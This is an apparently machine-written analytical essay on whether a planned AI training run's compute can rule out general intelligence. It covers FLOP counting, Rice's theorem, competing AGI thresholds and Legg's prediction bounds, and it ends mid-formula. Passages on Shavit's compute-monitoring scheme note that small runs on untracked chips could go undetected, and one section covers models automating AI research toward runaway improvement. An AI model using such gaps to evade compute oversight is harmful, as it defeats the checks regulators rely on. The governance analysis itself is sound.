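# Ruling out general intelligence from a training run's compute

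## What an exclusion argument claims

An exclusion argument is an argument, made before developers train an AI system, that the planned training cannot produce a system at or above a stated level of ability. Here that level is general intelligence, roughly the capacity to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The argument is that the training run will use too little computation to reach that level, whatever the details of the model. If the argument is sound, a regulator or a safety team can know before training that the model will not have general intelligence.

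### Training runs and how to count them

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers from data. The computers feed the network a batch of examples (for a language model, stretches of text whose next word it must predict), measure the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. They repeat this thousands or millions of times. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to monitor training runs, reports that they usually use hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, connected by fast links, for weeks or months.

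Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) There are two common ways to calculate the total. The first uses the size of the model and its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), two to compute the prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The second multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the running time. A single modern chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, enough to train a small research model. A hundred thousand such chips running for a hundred days perform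 3.5 × 10^26. The largest runs of 2025 and 2026 probably used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, roughly ten million times as much as the small research model, though developers seldom publish the figure and outsiders have to infer it.

After the main run, developers train the same parameters further in post-training, on chosen examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, where the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Each answer the finished model gives also uses computation (inference compute), and a user can often get a better answer by letting the model work for longer. A compute figure quoted for a model may not include all three stages, so it helps to check which ones it covers.

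### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Any generally intelligent system reaches capability threshold T.
2. Reaching T takes at least R operations of training compute, by any method in a stated class.
3. This run uses fewer than R operations.
4. Nothing that anyone does afterwards, to the model or with it, closes the gap.

Therefore this run will not lead to general intelligence.

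The argument is valid, so it can fail only if a premise is false. Premises 2 and 3 imply that the model is below T when the run ends, premise 4 implies that it stays below T, and premise 1 implies that a model below T is not generally intelligent.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose T is expert-level performance in each of fifty professions and R is 10^28 FLOP. A company plans a run of 10^26 FLOP, and its engineers believe that post-training and generous use could help at most as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. The system would then be equivalent to at most 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of R, so the run is excluded.

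The argument fails if any one of its four premises is false, even if the other three are true. Premise 1 is false if a system can be an expert in forty-eight of the fifty professions, hopeless in the other two, and still generally intelligent by any sensible standard. The company might then build such a system without reaching T. Premise 2 is false if 10^28 FLOP is only what the most efficient method tried so far needs, and a better method reaches T with 10^25. The planned run would then be ten times larger than necessary. Premise 3 is false if the company starts from the parameters of an older model that took 10^28 FLOP to train, because the new run's measured compute would be 10^26 FLOP but the true total would be about a hundred times that. Premise 4 is false if post-training and use are worth a factor of a thousand instead of ten, which would bring the system to the equivalent of 10^29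 FLOP, ten times the 10^28 threshold.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Most of the confusion is about premise 2, which needs a lower bound. Suppose two towns are 300 kilometres apart, and Ana drove from one to the other in five hours. Her trip shows that five hours is enough, so it gives an upper bound on the time the journey requires, but it doesn't show whether four hours or three would also be enough. If no car on that road can go faster than 150 kilometres an hour, then every drive takes at least two hours, which is a lower bound.

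If Ben set off ninety minutes ago, he has not arrived, because no car can make the trip that quickly. If he set off three hours ago, we can't tell whether he has arrived. Ana showed only that a person can make the trip in five hours, which doesn't rule out a faster trip. The lower bound holds only for cars, and Ben may have a helicopter, so premise 2 has to name the class of methods it covers.

An exclusion argument needs a lower bound on training compute. An existing system that has some ability, whether a trained model or a human brain, shows only that a certain amount of computation was enough for one method, and another method might need less. Even a correct lower bound can be far too low to exclude any training run that anyone plans.

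### Why not inspect the algorithm?

Counting operations is an indirect way to learn what a program will be able to do, but a reader can learn very little about a trained model's abilities from its training code, which describes how the parameters will change. Watching the run from outside helps even less, since, as Shavit points out, a run that serves society and a run that serves criminals need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

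Several authors also rely heavily on a theoretical obstacle that goes back to the halting problem, the problem of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for every case. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, that is, on which outputs it gives for which inputs. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of this kind. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrate the theorem with a very simple behaviour, showing that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program computes n + 1.

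To prove this, suppose that some checker could always tell whether a program has property P. Assume that a program which never returns anything lacks P (if it has P, use the opposite property instead), and pick some program G that has P. Now take any program M and any input i, and write a new program N that first runs M on i, discards the result, and then does exactly what G would do with N's own input. If M stops on i, N behaves just like G and has P. If M never stops, N never returns anything and lacks P. The checker's answer for N would therefore reveal whether M stops on i, for any M and i. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof along these lines and illustrates it with a program that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on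 its own code, and then does the opposite of whatever the checker answered.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the theorem to intelligence. Some programs display superintelligence and others do not, so the property is non-trivial, and they conclude that people might not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, develops the idea for general intelligence, which he defines relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget of computation, memory, data, time and tool calls. His theorem is that no computable procedure can take the description of any agent and always correctly determine whether the agent meets the definition, and the same limit applies to an agent that examines itself.

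### How far the theorem reaches

Rice's theorem does not reach as far as these conclusions suggest. It excludes a checker that works for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular one. Anyone can see, for example, that a one-line program that adds one to its input computes n + 1. Melo and colleagues start from components with a proven property and combine them only by operations that preserve it, so every system built this way has the property too. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but they doubt that such restrictions could hold for a machine whose input is the state of the world.

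A second limit is that Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's input-output behavior. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence is probably not such a property. Few people would call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year over each reply, even if its answers were as good as ever. If intelligence requires an answer within some time limit, then padding an intelligent program with idle loops until it overruns the limit produces a program that has the same outputs but is not intelligent. Intelligence would then depend on how a program computes, and the theorem would not apply. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues made a logical error. He does not claim that a general test for intelligence exists, since he shows that some properties outside the theorem are also undecidable. He considers the question open until someone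 defines intelligence formally.

The same objection seems to apply to Majumdar, whose agents all stay within a budget. In the proof above, program N has to run M for as long as M runs. An agent that does this can exceed any budget, which excludes it from the class Majumdar considers. Majumdar invokes Rice's theorem without adapting that step to agents with budgets. If the family of tasks is finite, a certifier could also run each agent on every task until the budget runs out and add up the scores.

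Finite systems escape the plain form of the theorem for a related reason. A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and then stops. As Melo and colleagues observe, if the input is L bits long, one can try all 2^L inputs and check each output, so the question is decidable in principle. But forty characters of plain text take up about 320 bits, and 2^320 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the search is infeasible in practice. If the network runs in a loop as an agent, taking its own outputs as inputs, it is no longer guaranteed to stop unless its designers limit the number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a similar distinction about safety rather than intelligence in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Exhaustive search can settle any question about one fixed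 finite system, although the computation may be infeasible. No algorithm can settle whether a safety property holds across all possible finite systems.

My reading of this literature would be that the hopeless cost does more of the work than the theorem.

 For anyone facing a real network, an impossible search and an impossible algorithm come to much the same thing.

### What a compute count offers instead

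Gumbau Mezquita also notes that structural properties, such as whether the description of a machine has at most a hundred states, are decidable and fall outside Rice's theorem. The size of a training run is this kind of property. A developer can calculate it from the plan before training starts, using either of the multiplications given earlier.

Checking a developer who may be lying takes more effort. In Shavit's proposed scheme, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in their memory, and the developer keeps a record of the training. Inspectors then take a random sample of chips and check whether the recorded training would have produced their snapshots. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory onwards to prevent anyone from building up a hidden stock. Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved problems. When he wrote, hundreds of thousands of chips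 were already in circulation, many without the necessary security features, so a run small enough to fit on untracked hardware could go undetected. Still, these are problems of engineering and inspection, and a large run leaves plenty of physical evidence.

The compute count establishes only premise 3. Shavit himself warned that extrapolating from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate compute to performance, could not yet reliably predict what a model would be able to do. Premise 2 covers every method in its class, including methods nobody has invented, so someone who reasons from compute instead of inspecting one algorithm must show that no algorithm in the class could succeed within the budget.

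### Claims that resemble it

An exclusion argument concerns one training run, though people easily mistake it for a forecast of when general intelligence will arrive. A forecast yields a date and requires estimates of how fast budgets will grow and methods improve. An exclusion argument can be right about a run this year even if a larger run next year succeeds, so a forecaster who expects general intelligence within two years can consistently accept it. Majumdar calls any talk of AGI, dated or undated, meaningless unless the speaker specifies the tasks and how to score them, and the same requirement applies to threshold T.

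An exclusion argument leaves open the possibility that machines might be intelligent given enough computation. It is therefore more modest than the declarations Fox recalls, in which prominent computer scientists said that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top-ranked professional at Go. Machines went on to do both. Those mistakes are still a reason for caution, because the claim that no method could produce general intelligence with fewer than R operations is also a claim about what nobody will ever manage.

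Testers can set a finished model tasks, whereas an exclusion argument has to be made before the model is trained, when only a plan and a budget exist.

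## Which capability threshold has to be ruled out

Premise 1, that any generally intelligent system reaches the threshold T, is false if T is higher than general intelligence. If T is very low, the premise is safe, but showing that a run stays below T is harder. Researchers, companies and treaty drafters use at least six kinds of threshold, and a planned run can be far below one and well above another.

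### The candidates

The highest threshold is superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of such systems. It places artificial general intelligence (AGI) below superintelligence, meaning systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains.

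"Human level" doesn't specify which humans, or how much better than them a system has to be. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single level with five. A general system reaches a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including ones such as learning a new skill. It doesn't have to perform physical tasks.

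| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human |

A general system at level 5 is a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at level 1 and think that level 2 best fits many older definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that work largely on their own and do better than people at most paid work, which Morris and colleagues place nearer level 4. So two people who both talk about ruling out AGI may mean thresholds two levels apart.

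The percentiles also depend on the comparison group. Suppose that 3% of adults can program. A system that programs better than 98% of all adults beats everyone who can't program but only a third of those who can, so it is at the 33rd percentile of programmers. Morris and colleagues compare the system with people who have the relevant skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another framework from Google DeepMind, uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice of sample probably matters less for the ten broad faculties it tests, such as attention, memory and social cognition, than it does for programming.

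*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models in ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10%, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it.

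Two other thresholds concern particular abilities. One is the ability to automate AI research, and the other is a single dangerous ability, such as helping someone acquire a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how AI companies set capability thresholds of this sort, beyond which they consider a system too risky without further safety measures. The paper favors using training compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk.

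### Which exclusions carry over

Some of these thresholds include others. Any system at level 3, 4 or 5 is also at level 2, so showing that a run can't reach level 2 also rules out the higher levels.

The compute requirements follow the same order. Call the lower threshold L and the higher one H, and suppose that every system which reaches H also reaches L. The cheapest way of reaching H is then also a way of reaching L, so the requirement for L is at most the requirement for H:

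R(L) ≤ R(H)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that level 2 requires 10^27 FLOP and superintelligence requires 10^30. A run of 10^26 FLOP can reach neither. A run of 10^28 is a hundred times too small for superintelligence but ten times larger than level 2 requires. A company could truthfully say that this run can't produce superintelligence, even though it might produce a system that does most intellectual work as well as a skilled adult. Ruling out superintelligence is easier than ruling out level 2, so it is worth checking which one a speaker has argued for.

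Other thresholds don't imply each other. Hendrycks and colleagues measure what well-educated individuals can often do and leave out specialised professional skill. Most well-educated adults can't do machine learning research, so a system could score 100% on their measure and be unable to automate that research. A system might also be a superb AI researcher but have no musical judgment, which their auditory domain includes.

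Dangerous abilities are just as loosely connected to generality. Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. A narrow system could be just as good at something harmful, so proving that a training run can't produce general intelligence wouldn't rule out any of the dangers from narrow systems.

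Researchers also disagree about where automated AI research belongs in the order of capabilities. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes three levels. Level 2 systems can fully replace people in real-world work, but AI development still depends on people until level 3, so ruling out level 2 also rules out self-improving AI. Scher and colleagues worry about automated AI research because it could come before superintelligence and speed its arrival. If AI research is easier to automate than many other professions, a training run could produce a system that falls short of human level overall but can still improve AI by itself.

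### Stopping before general intelligence

This possibility is the main reason to choose a threshold below general intelligence. Suppose that reaching general intelligence takes 10^28 FLOP with the training methods known today, and that a company plans a run of 10^26, a hundredth of that amount. The finished model is mediocre at most professions but good at machine learning research. The company runs thousands of copies of it for a year, and the copies and the staff together find a method that reaches general intelligence with only 10^25 FLOP, which a thousand modern chips can perform in about ten months.

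A bound on known methods would fail if the model discovered better ones, while a bound on every possible method would still hold. People who take this possibility seriously conclude that T should be the lowest capability level from which a system and its users could reach general intelligence without another large training run.

Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned about superintelligence, but their draft aims to stop AI development earlier, before anyone creates AGI systems that could automate AI research. They argue that once AI systems do this research, a feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, too fast for governments to respond. For the same reason, the draft restricts research into better algorithms as well as limiting the FLOP used in training runs.

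*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) traces the idea of such a tipping point to the 1960s and describes it as a critical level of self-improvement, beyond which each improved system is better at finding the next improvement. The review also cites the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked why the critical level should be near the human one. Walsh meant this as a reason to doubt that runaway improvement will happen, but it is an equally good reason not to assume that everything below human level is safe, because the critical level, if there is one, could be lower. Eric Drexler, also cited in the review, argues that AI research could become superhuman as separate tools gradually automate its steps, even if none of them pursues goals of its own. Testing each tool in isolation would then miss what the tools and their users can do together.

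The first objection to so low a threshold is that it could forbid models that are narrow or useful for other work. A model that only rewrites training code to run faster can't hold a conversation or plan a holiday, but it might well speed up AI research enough to cross the threshold. Any good programming assistant also helps AI researchers to some degree, and the same assistant helps hospitals and accountants. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of beneficial capabilities and list it among the downsides of their proposal.

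If the threshold is low, a regulator may also be unable to show that a run stays below it, even when the run is nowhere near general intelligence. Reporting that general intelligence "could not be ruled out" would then be misleading, because the regulator tested for a lesser capability.

The definition also has to count only what the system adds, because human researchers already find better methods without any AI. If they would eventually get to general intelligence on their own, then every system meets the definition, even one that contributes nothing. One possible test is whether the system's users could get there within three years when they could not have done so without it. The definition should also specify the size of "another large run" in FLOP.

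Even after these repairs, ability at AI research can't serve as T by itself, because a generally intelligent system might lack it, which would make premise 1 false. T would have to be a combination, such as "is generally intelligent, or can enable its users to build a generally intelligent system within three years without another training run above 10^25 FLOP". Every generally intelligent system meets this threshold through the first condition.

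The objections show that a low threshold should be labeled accurately, but they don't remove the danger it addresses. If T is set at full general intelligence, premise 4 still requires showing that research done with the model won't close the remaining gap. If T is lowered to cover that research, premise 2 becomes harder to establish, because it then requires a lower bound on the compute needed for a useful AI researcher. The lower threshold seems better for a regulator who wants to prevent general intelligence altogether, because the question of the model's research ability then has to be answered before training. The higher one is a fairer description if a company only wants to say what its next model will be.

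### Average, weakest or strongest skill

Whichever level is chosen, someone has to decide what counts as a whole system reaching it, because current AI systems are uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question perfectly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Performance varies even more between whole fields of ability. The following profile is for a hypothetical system, and each figure is the percentage of people in a human sample that it outperforms.

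| Ability | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Programming | 99 |
| Mathematics | 98 |
| Factual knowledge | 97 |
| Reading and writing | 92 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 85 |
| Planning | 70 |
| Vision | 60 |
| Hearing and speech | 60 |
| Social understanding | 55 |
| Learning and remembering over weeks | 4 |

If general intelligence means an average above the human median, the system easily qualifies, with an average of 72. If it means reaching the median in every ability, the system fails because its memory falls short. If the threshold is the 95th percentile in a single ability, as it might be for dangerous programming skill, the system passes. A rule like Morris and colleagues' would use the share of abilities above the bar. Nine of the system's ten abilities are above the median, which is probably enough for level 2, but only four are above the 90th percentile, so it is not at level 3.

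*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of their domain scores, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however high its other scores. This flaw in averaging doesn't affect the official threshold of 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain. But if the threshold were lowered to 90%, a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would pass.

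An average also depends on the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the total to a sensory and motor domain and the other half to the mean of the cognitive ones. A program with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to sense or move would get 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills and touch out of their test, so the same program could score 100% on it.

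Judging a system by its weakest skill avoids these problems. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties they list can't match the generality of human intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that "all tasks at expert level" remains a coherent definition however uneven progress is. By contrast, a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

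But Morris and colleagues observe that no person performs consistently across all possible tasks either, and they expect a sensible pass mark to be very high but below 100%. They leave the exact figure as an open research question. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives a reason to be stricter with machines than with people. Competent adults compensate for their weaknesses, as when a student who tends to put off work gets a bad mark and studies harder. Current models often don't, so the same weakness can do more damage in a model than in a person.

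Basing an exclusion argument on the system's weakest skill makes the argument easier, because the run only has to fall short somewhere, but the result can be nearly worthless. In the invented profile, memory is the only ability below the median, and a developer might supply it after training by adding a database in which the model stores and looks up notes. Reynolds notes that many models already use external retrieval or very long inputs as a substitute for lasting memory. A weakness supports the exclusion only if it comes from a lack of training compute and nobody can easily fix it afterwards.

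### General at what, and with what budget

Majumdar defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks and a budget, and argues that the popular definitions need the same qualification. "Human-level" has no standard human as its reference, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools. People are not general in any formal sense either, because they fail at tasks such as large-scale arithmetic that are trivial for machines. "Able to solve any problem", taken literally, would include the halting problem, so no program could qualify. If one narrows the problems until a program could solve them all, the definition depends entirely on which problems are chosen.

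The scoring method matters as much as the tasks. Majumdar considers two scores for an agent that faces tasks drawn at random. The first is its expected performance. The second is the highest level it reaches on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the tasks, where δ is the share of failures the evaluator tolerates. Suppose an agent scores 1 on 95% of tasks and 0 on the other 5%. Its expected performance is 0.95. Its second score is 1 if δ is 5%, but 0 if δ is 1%.

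Whether an agent counts as generally intelligent can also depend on the mix of tasks. If the failed tasks become slightly more common and make up 5.1% of the total, the same agent's score at δ = 5% drops from 1 to 0. Majumdar proves a general version of this result and concludes that nobody can establish general intelligence independently of a distribution of tasks.

This is less of an obstacle to an exclusion argument than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues answer the complaint about the standard human by fixing a sample of people and giving them the same tasks under the same conditions as the machine. The sudden drop occurs only when the agent is right at the threshold. If the mix of tasks shifts by one percentage point, the share on which the agent succeeds changes by at most one percentage point, so a system that would succeed on 40% of tasks when T requires 95% stays far below T under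 any small shift. Majumdar's argument does count against treating an exclusion proved for office work as if it covered science.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" and said he believed the model met the bar for AGI. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials don't formally claim AGI. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, but Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions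 and that such announcements confuse the debate unless the speaker first defines the term.

The two sides can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra solved nearly everything in one test set-up and under two thirds in another. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, accepts the higher figure as a real result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation also maintains that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

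People disagree about whether Astra is AGI because they define AGI differently. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI, because breadth is what matters and the models could discuss and attempt almost anything. Astra and GPT-4 both meet that standard. The definition in OpenAI's charter is stricter, requiring a system to outperform humans at most valuable work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. These scores can't show whether Astra meets the charter's definition, because that depends on how often people succeed at the same tasks. Under the definition by Hendrycks, Marcus and colleagues, Astra would need full marks in all ten domains, including memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

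Whether Astra counts as generally intelligent affects what can be ruled out for other runs. If it does, the compute that trained it was enough, and any claim that general intelligence requires more is false; otherwise, Astra doesn't refute those claims. The choice of T therefore determines which exclusion arguments Astra is a counterexample to.

### What a usable threshold states

To support an exclusion argument, a threshold has to specify the tasks, the success rate, the resources and the help allowed. Whoever sets the threshold has to fix all four before training starts, or they could adjust it to fit the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the levels of Morris and colleagues on this point, because they have no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark that keeps gaining new tasks,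 which suits measuring progress, but an exclusion argument needs a dated copy of that benchmark.

The tasks can be defined by a list or by a rule for drawing them at random. The test questions should stay secret so that a model can't have seen the answers in training. The threshold should include a minimum success rate overall and a minimum for the system's worst field.

Resources include time and money. For example, Burnell and colleagues write that a system that fixes a programming bug in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours. The definition of full AGI in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a system to deliver finished work at a price competitive with expert teams.

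Help can come from tools or people. Burnell and colleagues would test the system with its built-in tools, since users will have them, but they note that a model that looks up a historical date on the internet shows that it can search, not that it remembers the date. They argue that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools. Human assistance also needs a rule, because a supervisor can catch mistakes that a system working alone would have to notice itself.

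A threshold could require the system to complete at least 80% of tasks drawn at random from a sealed collection covering fifty professions, and at least 60% in each profession. The system must take no longer than the median practitioner and cost no more than that person's wage. It may use a web browser, a programming environment and a store for its own notes, but nobody may help it after setting the task. Allowing a supervisor to correct it once an hour would make the threshold easier to reach, so the compute required could only stay the same or fall.

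## Mathematical lower bounds on learning and prediction

A mathematical proof would be the most convincing support for premise 2, the lower bound R on training compute, because it can cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Computer scientists have proved several limits on what programs can learn or predict, and some present their results as limits on artificial intelligence, but none of these proofs gives a value for R.

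### Legg's theorem on prediction

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asks whether a short program could learn to predict every reasonably simple infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that receives the symbols so far and guesses the next one. It learns to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that every guess is right from some point on. It can take any amount of time to make each guess, and nobody has to know when the mistakes will stop.

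Legg measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates a sequence. The sequence 010101... has very low complexity. A thousand coin tosses followed by endless 0s almost certainly has complexity of about a thousand bits, because the program has to contain the tosses. The complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. Switching programming languages changes these lengths by at most a constant, since a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

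Some very simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 gets about half of the thousand tosses wrong and then makes no more mistakes. This might raise the hope that a short, clever program could learn everything.

Legg shows that no single predictor can learn every sequence. For any predictor p, we can build a sequence on which p is always wrong by making each symbol the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the previous symbols. If p starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the result is 101010..., a simple pattern that p never learns. A better predictor would learn this pattern, but the same procedure would produce a different sequence on which it fails.

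The sequence is also hardly more complex than p. A program that generates it needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for running p and flipping the answer. If K stands for complexity, ω for the sequence and c for the length of those instructions, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

Randomizing its guesses doesn't help p. The generating program can estimate how likely p is to guess 1 and output whichever symbol p is less likely to guess, so p does no better than a coin toss.

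The main theorem follows in a few steps. Suppose p can learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less. It can't learn the sequence ω built from its own mistakes, so the complexity of ω must be greater than n. But the complexity of ω is at most K(p) + c. Therefore

K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long. Legg also shows that this bound is nearly exact, by describing a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It stores the number of programs of n bits or fewer that generate endless sequences. To predict each symbol, it runs all programs of n bits or fewer in parallel until that many have produced enough symbols, then copies the next symbol from one whose output matches the data so far. For n = 1,000, storing the number takes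 about 1,021 bits.

### Running time and what mathematics can prove

Legg extends the result to running time, which matters because a limit on program length doesn't limit computation. Flipping one bit takes almost no time, so generating the next symbol of ω takes about as long as p takes to guess it, and the proof still works with time in place of length. A predictor that can learn every sequence whose symbols each take up to t steps to generate must spend about t steps or more on a guess. The same holds for memory.

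This is the closest Legg comes to a compute requirement, but it concerns the compute needed for each guess, not for training as in premise 2. Legg doesn't separate the two. His predictor receives the whole history again before every guess and does all its learning at that point.

Legg also proves a limit on formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of proof. If a consistent formal system can express statements such as "program p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n", there is a value of n above which it can't prove any such statement, even though many of them are true.

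The argument uses a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, and then outputs that predictor. The program has to contain the axioms, the search instructions and n, but n takes very few bits to write down. If the axioms and search instructions take 1,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program is about 1,030 bits long. If the search succeeded, the program would be a 1,030-bit description of a predictor that, by the main theorem, needs about a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems the limit applies from an n of around 1,000.

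Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs, but this result applies to every sufficiently powerful predictor individually. However, it only rules out proofs that a predictor is powerful. Proving that a predictor is weak can be easy, because a 500-bit program can't learn every sequence with a complexity of 10,000 bits, and a program's length is easy to check. An exclusion argument needs a proof of weakness, so incompleteness isn't the obstacle to making one.

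### Why it gives no number of FLOP

Legg's main theorem is stated in terms of program length, in bits. GPT-3's parameters take up about 2.8 trillion bits, at 16 bits each, so the theorem implies that GPT-3 can't learn every sequence with a complexity much above that. This would rule out GPT-3 being generally intelligent only if general intelligence required learning all such sequences, and nobody has given a reason to think it does.

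People can't predict every sequence up to some high complexity either. If a person's guesses come from a computable process, a program that simulates the person can generate a sequence on which the person is always wrong. A threshold that requires success on every sequence up to that complexity would therefore exclude people, and premise 1 would be false.

The sequences that require long predictors are also very unusual. Legg describes one short predictor that can learn any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate once n is large, so none of these sequences requires a long predictor. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, discards those that disagree with the data, and predicts the next symbol from the first program left. This is extremely slow. After only 50 symbols, the next guess takes about 5 × 10^30 steps, thousands of times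 more than the largest training runs of 2026.

A sequence that requires a long predictor must therefore, for infinitely many values of n, take at least 2^n steps to reach its nth symbol. When n is 100, 2^n is about 10^30. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute. Speech, share prices and chess games come from processes that finish in a reasonable time, so the bound doesn't establish how long a program must be to predict them.

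Legg concludes that powerful predictors must be complex and that developing them will have to rely mostly on experiment, but he doesn't present the theorem as an argument against general intelligence. For further work, he suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and studying how quickly a predictor learns.

### The Ingenia theorem

A more recent proof takes limited time and data into account, and its conclusion is directly about general intelligence. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n^3, and intractable if no such algorithm exists. For n = 100, n^3 is a million, whereas 2^n is about 10^30.

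Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create a program that behaves like a human. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Situations are strings of n bits, and each has a set of appropriate behaviours. The data contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Her program must stay within a given size.

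She also has a very low bar to clear. If there are eight possible behaviours and two of them are appropriate, a random choice is appropriate 25% of the time, and her program has to do only slightly better, at 25.1% for example. In symbols, A is the program, s is a situation, B is the set of all behaviours and B_s is the set of appropriate ones. The program must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

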